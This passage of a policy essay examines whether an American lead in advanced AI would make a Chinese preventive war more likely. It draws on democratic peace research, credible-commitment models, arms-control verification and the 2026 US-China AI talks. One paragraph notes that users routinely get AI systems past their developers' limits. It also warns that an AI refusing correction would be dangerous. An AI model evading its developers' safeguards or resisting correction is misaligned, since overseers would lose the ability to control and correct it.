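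A defender of Schweller could therefore dismiss almost any democratic case by pointing to another cause. But the same standard would also rule out most of the authoritarian cases, including Germany in 1914, where ambition and fear of revolution are serious rival explanations. If one standard applies to both, the difference between democracies and autocracies is probably a matter of degree.

The cases are still compatible with a narrower version of Schweller's claim, limited to strong opponents. Iraq in 2003 was far weaker than the United States, and Egypt had no means of destroying Israel in 1956. None of the states on Levy's list was a nuclear power or a great power about to overtake the democracy that attacked it. This fits Schweller's footnote about weak opponents, and it makes the counterexamples weak evidence of how Washington would treat a strong China.

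Levy thinks it plausible that democracies are less likely than other states to choose preventive war. One reason he gives is that elected leaders have short time horizons. A president who fights now has to answer for the casualties, whereas the harm from decline falls mostly on a successor. Democratic leaders are also more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after losing a war.

This reasoning makes the autocracy look more dangerous. China abolished the term limit on its presidency in 2018, so Xi Jinping may expect to still be in power when an American lead in AI starts to harm China. He would then have more reason than an American president to care about the balance of power in ten years, and in the bargaining models, caring more about the future makes a declining state more willing to fight.

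### What American voters think of preventive war

If public opinion restrains democracies from preventive war, surveys should show opposition to it. Silverstone (2005), in *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*, looked for this opposition in the debate over Iraq and in a national survey he ran in November 2003. When he asked respondents about the principle alone, 76% agreed that the United States should not attack states that pose no imminent threat, and 18% disagreed.

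Much of that agreement disappeared once the questions became specific. When asked about a country developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, 50% supported using force and 43% opposed it. When asked about Iran, if it was suspected of developing nuclear weapons, 47% supported force and 43% opposed it. Conservatives and Republicans supported force by very large margins, while liberals and Democrats opposed it by equally large margins.

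In the October 2002 debate on Iraq, 22% of senators and 23% of representatives rejected preventive war on moral grounds. This was the most common reason for opposing the war, but far fewer than half of the members gave it. Silverstone concluded that Americans have no general norm against preventive war. The survey came two years after the September 2001 attacks, when fear of terrorism was unusually high, so it may overstate support for preventive war in calmer times. But a government that felt threatened by AGI would probably not be deciding in calm times.

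Voters may also restrain their leaders less when they have less to lose from war. In *Democratic Militarism*, Caverley asks when voters moderate foreign policy and when they encourage their leaders to use force. He observes that rich democracies now prepare for war mainly by spending money, whereas they once had to mobilise large numbers of people. If AI lets a country fight with drones and software, most voters will have little to lose from a small war except taxes. A war with China could still kill enormous numbers of them, but they might expect to lose almost nothing from a cyberattack on a Chinese laboratory.

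### What the theory's explanations imply for a mixed pair

Researchers' explanations for the democratic peace are more informative about China and the United States than the finding itself. In *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013), Fearon argues on economic grounds that the citizens of a democracy have little to gain by conquering another democracy. The new territory would not lower their taxes or improve their public services unless a larger state was more efficient, and in that case both populations would prefer to unite peacefully.

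A king who lives off taxes, by contrast, gains income from every village he conquers. Two neighbouring kings therefore have good reason to fear each other, and both have to arm. They may then go to war for preventive reasons or because bargaining fails. The cost of staying armed makes war more likely, since a king who wins no longer has to pay for deterrence.

The same logic suggests a problem between a democracy and an autocracy. A democracy next to a king has to arm even if it wants no territory. Its citizens would save that money if a democracy replaced the king, so they have a reason to want regime change that they would not have with another democracy. The king can work this out too. A modern ruling party does not live off conquered villages, but it has the same reason to fear a stronger democracy, which may prefer to see the party lose power even if it has no interest in the country's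 land.

A second line of work attributes the democratic peace to democracies' shared satisfaction with the international order. In *Regime Types and Status Quo Evaluations* (1996), Douglas Lemke and William Reed start from power transition theory, in which the states that challenge the dominant state are those dissatisfied with that order. For about two centuries the dominant state was a democracy, first Britain and then the United States, and it shaped the order to suit states like itself. Other democracies were therefore mostly satisfied and had little to fight about.

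If Lemke and Reed are right, a state's satisfaction with the existing order matters more than its form of government, and an autocracy that benefits from that order can live in peace with a leading democracy. Most versions of democratic peace theory are less hopeful about such a pair. China has become rich through trade under American-led rules, but it objects to American alliances in Asia, American support for Taiwan, and export controls on chips. On this account, a democratic lead in AI would be safer if China received a good share of the benefits, and more dangerous if the leader used AI to tighten rules that China already resents.

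Satisfaction is hard to observe, however, so researchers usually infer it from signs such as a state's alliances. Lemke and Reed also explain a past pattern, but a state content with its place today may still fight because it fears worse terms in ten years.

Michael Doyle argues in *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (1983) that liberal states trust each other partly because their governments rest on the consent of the people. They distrust governments that rule without consent, reasoning that a regime that coerces its own citizens will probably do the same to foreigners. The habits that keep the peace among liberal states can therefore worsen conflict with illiberal ones.

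Doyle thought liberal states were sometimes too aggressive and at other times too complacent, slow to arm and reluctant to support an illiberal ally they needed. A lagging autocracy might therefore face a leading democracy whose policy swings between neglect and hostility, making it hard to predict how the democracy would use its advantage.

### Which countries democracies want to strike

Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested Doyle's claim about distrust with a scenario very close to the problem of preventive war. For *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), they surveyed 762 people in Britain and 1,273 in the United States in 2010. Everyone read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and would soon have its first bomb. The researchers told a random selection of respondents that the country was a democracy and the rest that it was not. They independently varied some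 other facts, such as whether the country was an ally, and then asked whether the respondent's own country should attack the weapons development sites.

| Respondents who favoured a strike | Target is not a democracy | Target is a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 34% | 21% | 13 points |
| United States | 53% | 42% | 11 points |

Tomz and Weeks assigned the versions at random, so the difference must come from what people read about the country's government. Respondents saw a democracy with nuclear weapons as less threatening than a non-democracy with them, and thought it more immoral to attack the democracy. Their expectations about a strike's cost or chance of success explained little of the difference.

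American respondents were less willing to bomb a democracy than a non-democracy, but many supported bombing even a democracy. About half would have bombed a non-democracy that had not attacked anyone, which is close to what Silverstone found seven years earlier with a different question. Two in five would have done so when the target was a democracy.

A later study, *Separate but Unequal* by Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy, suggests that the word "democracy" leads people to assume, without noticing, that a country is mostly white, and that this assumption explains much of their reluctance to attack it. If so, Americans might not trust a democratic China in the same way, and the theory would give less reason to expect peace even if China became a democracy.

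People in autocracies may also be reluctant to use force against democracies. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports this reluctance in a large survey experiment in China. In another experiment, run in Brazil and China, Chinese respondents did not distinguish between democracies and other countries once the researchers accounted for whether the United Nations had approved the attack. If the reluctance is real, it might slightly restrain Beijing. It would also make public opinion a weaker explanation of the democratic peace, since autocracies with similarly reluctant publics do fight democracies.

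Surveys measure what people say about an imaginary country, and governments may decide quite differently. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) therefore studied what states did between 1941 and 2000, collecting every case they could find in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Actual attacks are uncommon. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts a little more than a dozen on states without nuclear weapons since 1941, some of them during wars already under way.

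A nuclear programme was a more likely target when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state building the weapons was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policies were far apart. The estimate for earlier conflict is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and other researchers later reproduced it from the Fuhrmann and Kreps data. The United States and China fought each other in Korea between 1950 and 1953, and their foreign policies are often opposed. China is also highly autocratic, so all three conditions would hold for an American government considering a Chinese AGI project.

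In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps say that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation seems to deter attacks. This conflicts with the most famous cases, in which democracies mostly bombed countries that could not do them great harm in return. Their data set covers more cases, so it deserves more weight as a guide to ordinary retaliation. But it contains only targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show that a state would accept the risk of nuclear retaliation. The programmes it covers also existed to make weapons, whereas much of an AI industry serves ordinary businesses.

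### How this evidence could look from Beijing

A Chinese official who read these studies would learn that Americans are more willing to attack a country because it is not a democracy, and that governments have been more likely to consider striking highly autocratic countries. China can change what it builds and let inspectors in, but this would not remove the risk that comes from its form of government. Becoming a democracy would require the ruling party to give up its monopoly on power, which is what it most wants to protect.

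The effect in the surveys is only 11 points, and other factors mostly determine whether a state attacks. But small doubts about a rival's intentions can matter when the choice between attacking and waiting is close. In the earlier example with even odds of a large shift, fighting now was worth 4 units to the declining state, and waiting was worth 4.6 if its rival was generous later and 2.8 if not. The declining state will therefore wait only if it thinks the chance of generous treatment is at least two-thirds. A government that thinks democracies presume the worst about it may not be that confident.

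The autocracy's fear would not have to be entirely accurate to raise the risk of preventive war. Levy expects preventive action to be more likely when a declining state thinks its rival will exploit a stronger position. American officials may see their own country as obviously peaceful and treat Chinese alarm as propaganda. Doyle's argument suggests that they would more easily recognise the same alarm as real if it came from a democracy.

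On this evidence, a government would probably earn very little trust in Beijing by being democratic. That doesn't mean China would prefer an autocratic rival with the same lead. Autocracies have also coerced and invaded each other, and the Soviet Union came close to war with China in 1969.

### Whether democracy could spread and bring peace later

The best reply for people who cite the democratic peace is that the finding would apply later, if a democratic lead helped democracy spread until China became a democracy too. Amodei's hope that AI will help dissidents undermine repressive governments fits this reply. President Bill Clinton made a similar case for American policy after the Cold War, arguing that supporting democratisation would help to prevent wars.

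That could be a real and lasting benefit, but the two countries would first have to get there without a war. Mansfield and Snyder, in *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War*, agree that a world of mature democracies would probably be more peaceful, but criticise Clinton's view for overlooking the dangers on the way. The 1990s brought both democratisation and a great deal of nationalist conflict. They find that the danger of war rises when a transition stalls halfway in a country with weak institutions. Politicians then have to compete for mass support, often by appealing to nationalism, before courts, parties and a free press are strong enough to restrain them.

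China's state institutions are strong today, which on this account would make a gradual transition less dangerous. A sudden collapse of the party after a defeat in the AI race could be more dangerous. The new government could be harder to deal with than the present one if it had to compete for nationalist votes, with Taiwan's status unresolved and hundreds of nuclear weapons under its control.

The reply is also partly self-defeating, because the more convincingly its supporters argue that American AI will spread democracy to China, the more reason the Communist Party has to resist an American lead.

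Even a lasting peace would take time to make up for a dangerous transition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of war between the two countries is 0.5% a year if neither gains a large lead. A democratic lead raises the risk to 2% a year for ten years, after which China becomes a democracy and the risk falls to 0.1%. The chance of war in the first ten years is then about 18%, compared with 5% without the lead. It would take about 38 more years at the lower risk before the lead had reduced the total chance of war. The lead would look much better if the transition were assumed to be quick and safe. People disagree mostly about the risk during the transition, but democratic peace theory supports only the assumption that the risk would be low once China was a democracy.

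### Whether the United States still counts as a democracy

All these findings depend on how researchers classify governments. Their rules differ, and some are generous. Doyle counted a state as liberal if at least 30% of its men could vote, provided that women gained the vote within a generation of demanding it. A stricter rule would remove many nineteenth-century democracies from the record, along with some of the evidence for the democratic peace.

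The two best-known data sets now differ on whether the United States is a democracy. In its 2026 report, V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, moved the country from liberal democracy, the highest of its four categories, to electoral democracy, the second highest. The Polity project scores governments from −10 to 10 and usually counts a score of 6 or more as democratic. It lowered the United States to 5 for 2020 and raised it to 8 for 2021. In 2025 its researchers announced that they no longer considered the country a democracy. Both projects classify China as an autocracy.

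If Polity is right, neither the United States nor China is currently a democracy, and democratic peace theory still does not apply to them. The downgrade matters more for Schweller's argument. He expects a declining democracy to hold back because voters and institutions can stop a leader who wants a preventive war. Both projects downgraded the United States largely because they judged that limits on presidential power were weakening, and a president who faced fewer limits would find it easier to order a strike on a Chinese AI project.

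## Whether a democracy can promise not to exploit its lead

The limits on presidential power that might prevent an American strike on China could also make an American promise not to exploit a lead in AI more believable. If Beijing trusted that promise, it would have much less reason to attack while it still could. This is the strongest argument that the leading state's form of government matters, and unlike the democratic peace, it could apply to a democracy facing an autocracy.

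### Why a democracy's word might be worth more

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry examined how the winners of major wars have treated weaker states. A winner can take as much as possible while its advantage lasts, or it can bind itself to institutions that limit how it uses its power, so that weaker states accept its leadership. Ikenberry thought democracies were better at binding themselves because other governments can follow their debates and lobby their officials, and because policy changes slowly when many people have to agree to it. After 1945 the United States tied itself to Western Europe through NATO and other institutions, and most of its weaker partners wanted more American involvement.

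Charles Lipson's *Reliable Partners* (2003) argues that democracies rarely fight each other because they can make agreements that last. In his account, public debate helps a foreign government judge whether a promise is sincere, constitutional rules keep treaties in force when governments change, and leaders who break their word may be punished politically at home. If he is right, pairs of democracies have partly solved the commitment problem.

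Both arguments are somewhat weaker when the other country is an autocracy and an opponent. Ikenberry's best examples are allies that shared an enemy with the United States. Lipson's explanation depends on both countries being democracies, because each has to trust the other. China might believe an American promise of restraint, but the United States would still have to trust China not to steal the technology in the meantime.

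The closest precedent is the end of the Cold War, when a declining autocracy relied on the word of democracies. In February 1990 Secretary of State James Baker suggested to Mikhail Gorbachev that a united Germany could stay in NATO in return for an assurance that the alliance's jurisdiction would not move one inch east. Historians disagree about whether he meant only East Germany. The treaty on German unification kept foreign troops out of the former East Germany, and that promise has largely held. The treaty did not mention the rest of Eastern Europe, and in 1999 NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which had all asked to join. This supports Ikenberry's emphasis on formal institutions. It also suggests that Beijing should give little weight to spoken assurances from American officials.

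### Elections, secrecy and private companies

Even a written promise may not survive an election. In 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying with it. His predecessor had made the agreement, and there is little sign that voters held the withdrawal against Trump. Libya fared worse after Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 American and allied aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

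In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments can punish a broken promise only if the country that broke it still needs them, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not. A state that broke its promise would lose the admiration it could have earned by using AI peacefully, but Patell and Guest think that loss is probably too small to make a promise credible on its own.

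Congress is a weaker check than the Constitution suggests. Only Congress can declare war, but presidents have often started limited operations first and reported them within 48 hours. The law requires them to end "hostilities" after 60 days without approval, but in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya did not count as hostilities. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before any significant armed conflict, but it defined that as combat operations by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An automated first strike with AI-derived weapons might be over in hours and involve no soldiers, so it could end long before the 60-day limit and fall outside the bill's definition.

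American democratic institutions disclose the least about the weapons that would frighten China most. The Defense Department protects its most sensitive technology in special access programmes, and it may limit reporting on some of these to a handful of people on the relevant congressional committees. A president can sometimes tell only eight congressional leaders about covert action abroad, or inform Congress afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning Congress and the White House have disputed.

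Washington's limited control over private AI companies further complicates any promise. The companies' independence does not reassure Beijing either, because Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system as an extension of American state power. On balance, democracy adds most to the credibility of public commitments that take years to change, and much less to that of a promise about secret weapons that a president could use within hours.

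### What restraint would cover

Patell and Guest define restraint as showing that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten a rival's survival, even if it easily could. They call using AI this way "trampling". They think restraint would serve American interests because a preventive war would badly hurt the United States even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war.

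A promise only to respect China's survival would leave some of its fears unaddressed. In Fearon's model, a declining state fights because it expects worse terms in peacetime, and a United States that kept this promise could still press China over trade or Taiwan. Chinese leaders may also see no difference between the country's survival and the Communist Party's. Washington could promise not to invade, but it would be much harder to promise that American companies and campaigners would not use AI to help Chinese dissidents, as Amodei openly hopes they will.

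The promise would have to hold in a future very different from the present, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A fine that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a state's "type", the game theory term for its hidden preferences, changes over time. Most models of signalling assume that this never happens, but an election can replace a restrained government with an aggressive one, and the same leaders may become more aggressive once they see that they could dominate.

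### Four ways to back up a promise

A state can promise restraint without meaning it, so political scientists look for costly signals. Patell and Guest use a standard division of these into four kinds, which differ in when the state bears the cost and whether its later behaviour changes the amount.

| Signal | When the leading state pays | Example | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk | Works if the penalty at least equals the gain from trampling |
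| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty | Fails |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The continuing cost of that research | Fails |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Chips held by a third country | Works if the amount at stake at least equals the gain |

A small example shows why two of them fail. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war now, and the rival would lose 100 if it were exploited later. An aggressive leading state would gain 50 by exploiting the rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival does not know which kind of state it faces, and it will attack unless it sees a signal.

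If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained state would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would give up as much as 70, because it would both avoid the war and keep its chance to gain 50. No such signal can therefore distinguish the two, since any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would already have deterred the restrained one.

A penalty for breaking the promise can work even if the rival never finds out what the leading state really wants. If exploiting its lead would gain the state 50 but trigger a penalty of 60, even an aggressive state will hold back. A penalty of 40 would not deter it, because it would still come out 10 ahead. But a growing lead in AI might raise the gain from 50 to 80 after the two sides have agreed on a penalty of 60, which would then be too small.

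In this model, a rival usually cannot learn a state's intentions from its promise, because aggressive and non-aggressive states both make it. The exception is an aggressive state that fears being overtaken if it does not use its advantage, and would rather fight now than hold back later. It would refuse to make the promise if the penalty for breaking it were at least 70. The rival would then know that the state is aggressive and would attack.

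When the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government, the rival must rely on the leading state's intentions. It will wait only if the chance of being trampled is at most 20%, which is its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. Suppose the present government is restrained, but each presidential election has a 10% chance of producing a government that would trample the rival. The risk is 19% over two elections and 27% over three, so the rival would wait through two but not three. A large enough penalty would deter even an aggressive government, so the elections would not affect the rival's decision.

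The 20% limit depends on how much an attack would hurt the rival. If the rival could stop the leading state only through a nuclear war about as bad as being trampled, it would tolerate almost any risk of being trampled. If it could stop the leading state through covert sabotage, at a loss of 2, it would tolerate only a 2% risk. Promises that would prevent a missile strike may therefore fail to prevent sabotage.

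Penalties large enough to work are hard to arrange. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a state able to overpower its rival might also be able to take the chips back. That would be harder than attacking the rival alone, because it would have to attack both countries at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips.

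### Removing the ability to exploit a lead

The leading state could instead try to make trampling impossible or very difficult, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them against another country's sovereignty. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would have nothing to fear from those systems.

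Developers cannot yet build AI systems with reliable limits on military use. Users regularly get them to do things that their developers tried to prevent. Ordinary scientific research can also produce a technology that the armed forces could use without further help from AI. Even a well-behaved system might help to build a successor without such limits. Developers could try to make each generation refuse to do this, but that would be very difficult. It could also be dangerous, because people might then be unable to correct a system whose goals were wrong.

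Other guarantees would apply to weapons. An "active shield" could fire only in response to an attack, but its software would have to recognise a real attack, and both sides would have an incentive to fool it. A simpler version would disable a missile if it entered the rival's airspace, so the software would need only the missile's location. The United States could also set up a system that would shut down its own military data centres if the country struck first, but a rival might trigger the shutdown with false evidence.

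The Iran agreement is a partial precedent for automatic punishment. Any participant could start a process that restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. Britain, France and Germany did so in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, which shows that even an automatic penalty needs other governments to enforce it.

In the near term, Patell and Guest recommend combining several weaker measures. The government could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave, and appoint officials known for caution about using force. Congress could require earlier notice of covert action and bar the most secretive kind of special access programme for weapons derived from AI. These steps would strengthen the democratic checks that are supposed to make American promises credible. They could also backfire,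 since a rival might take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that the weapons were coming.

### Certain and uncertain rivals

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would struggle to credibly promise restraint to a rival that was certain America would gain a decisive advantage. Doing so might still be possible, but only with technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy effort. They are much more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain it, and whether Washington would exploit it at others' expense.

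In the example, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20% risk of being trampled. Suppose it thinks a United States with a decisive advantage would be 50% likely to trample it. If it is certain that the advantage is coming, the risk is 50% and it attacks. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, the total risk is 15% and it waits. A promise not to exploit the lead would also only have to last until the rival caught up or found another source of strength.

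This uncertainty may not last. An intelligence explosion could remove the first two doubts within weeks, but the guarantees that might satisfy a rival without those doubts would take years to build.

### Mutual pledges and resilience

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would make the promise official doctrine, be more open about its plans, and cooperate on shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr also wants better intelligence about Chinese AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and a broad effort to make American society harder to damage. He calls the combination Resilient Equilibrium.

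A pledge not to attack could change how much a Chinese government thinks attacking would add to the risk of war. If it expects war anyway, it sees little added risk in attacking. If it believed the pledge, it would see most of the risk as a result of its own attack. The pledge would also address the American temptation to strike first. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem on their own.

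His proposal relies on AI advancing through many small, uneven steps, so neither country ever faces a sudden, comprehensive disadvantage. He reports that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a similar view. If he is right, each shift in power is small enough for both sides to adapt, though a long series of small shifts can still cause a war. He concedes that this might not hold if there is a single decisive threshold. Resilient Equilibrium also seems to work best when the two countries are roughly level, but many supporters of a democratic lead want a large gap.

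Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. Their aim is to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than to win it.

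Resilience lowers the chance that an attack would succeed. In the earlier example, a missile strike is worthwhile only if that chance is above a third. The other half of the strategy protects the United States' later chance of winning, so Washington would have less reason to fear being overtaken. Neither half reduces what China expects to lose if the American lead grows. The strategy would ease that problem most directly if China adopted it too, because better defences would improve the weaker side's prospects after the shift.

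### Sharing the benefits

The leading state could also make waiting more attractive by offering rewards. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller discusses rewards such as joint AI development and technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms. He writes that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well and when neither side gains much by breaking the deal. He thinks this approach may suit other countries better than China for now, because reputations change slowly and Beijing will tend to notice whatever confirms its suspicions.

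A payment today adds to what the rising state can concede before power shifts. In the basic example, where the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, fighting is worth 4 units to it and the best credible peace is worth 2.8. An extra 1.2 units up front would close that gap. A promise to share future wealth would help less, because of the same commitment problem.

Giving the rival access to AI could reduce the shift in power, but the form of access matters. If Chinese companies used American models through a service that Washington could switch off, China would gain income but become more dependent on the United States. A copy of the model that China could keep would reassure it more, but Mueller notes that sharing technology tends to increase a rival's ability to attack. He suggests that even a project that included American allies but not China might reassure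 Beijing somewhat, if Beijing expected the allies to restrain Washington.

### Agreed limits and the problem of checking them

An agreement to limit capabilities would limit the shift in power itself, in line with Chadefaux's result that states can avoid war by bargaining over power. In the same example, peace becomes possible if the agreement keeps the weaker state's later chance of winning above about 0.23. The two sides could be unequal, but each would have to be able to verify that the other was complying.

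Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses look almost identical, so inspectors would have to see a great deal to find a violation. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or its car industry, but one who checked an AI model properly might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it.

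A promise of restraint is also hard to verify. Patell and Guest note that China would have to verify that the American systems it knows about are harmless and that no others exist. Ruling out others might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Democracy could help, since journalists and local planning disputes make a giant data centre hard to hide, though they reveal little about the models inside.

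Openness could also make a democracy less willing to sign. Sarah Kreps warns that a country that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She suggests moving in small, verifiable steps, such as tracking computing power and energy use. Chips that enforce limits themselves would go further, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that they might take several years to develop.

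Vaynman and Volpe propose making military uses of AI easier to recognise, instead of trying to limit AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military systems to carry verifiable digital marks, or to run on separate networks and special hardware. They point out that policy has created such differences before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s the missiles sat in remote hardened silos and the space rockets stood above ground.

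This could help states agree on limits for particular weapons. It would do less about a general lead in AI, because a civilian model could still be used to design weapons or make one economy far larger than the other. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the leading countries will reach major milestones at about the same time. A wide and growing lead would give the stronger side less reason to join an agreement.

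### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026 and again in Washington in September. Shortly before the second meeting, the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The next exchange in that dialogue is due in November.

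*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the American name does not mean the talks are about systems far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

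In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had launched an AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two governments also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). On 17 November, that month's talks were still due, and public statements had not explained who would staff the alert channel for superintelligence incidents or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

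An alert channel could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it would not change how much power either side expects to gain or lose. The exchange on testing may matter more in the long run, because the two countries would need shared methods before they could verify any limit. Regular talks would also give Beijing new evidence of American intentions after each change of government. Patell and Guest expect this to be diplomacy's main contribution to the type shift problem.

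The announced terms contain no promise about how the United States would use a lead in AI. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. Xi's remark suggests some common ground with Americans who worry about losing control of AI, but it does not show whether he would trust an American promise. If Mazarr is right that Chinese experts do not yet expect a decisive disadvantage, Beijing may see little reason to ask for such a promise. Washington could more easily make one believable now, while China and other countries can still punish the United States for breaking it.
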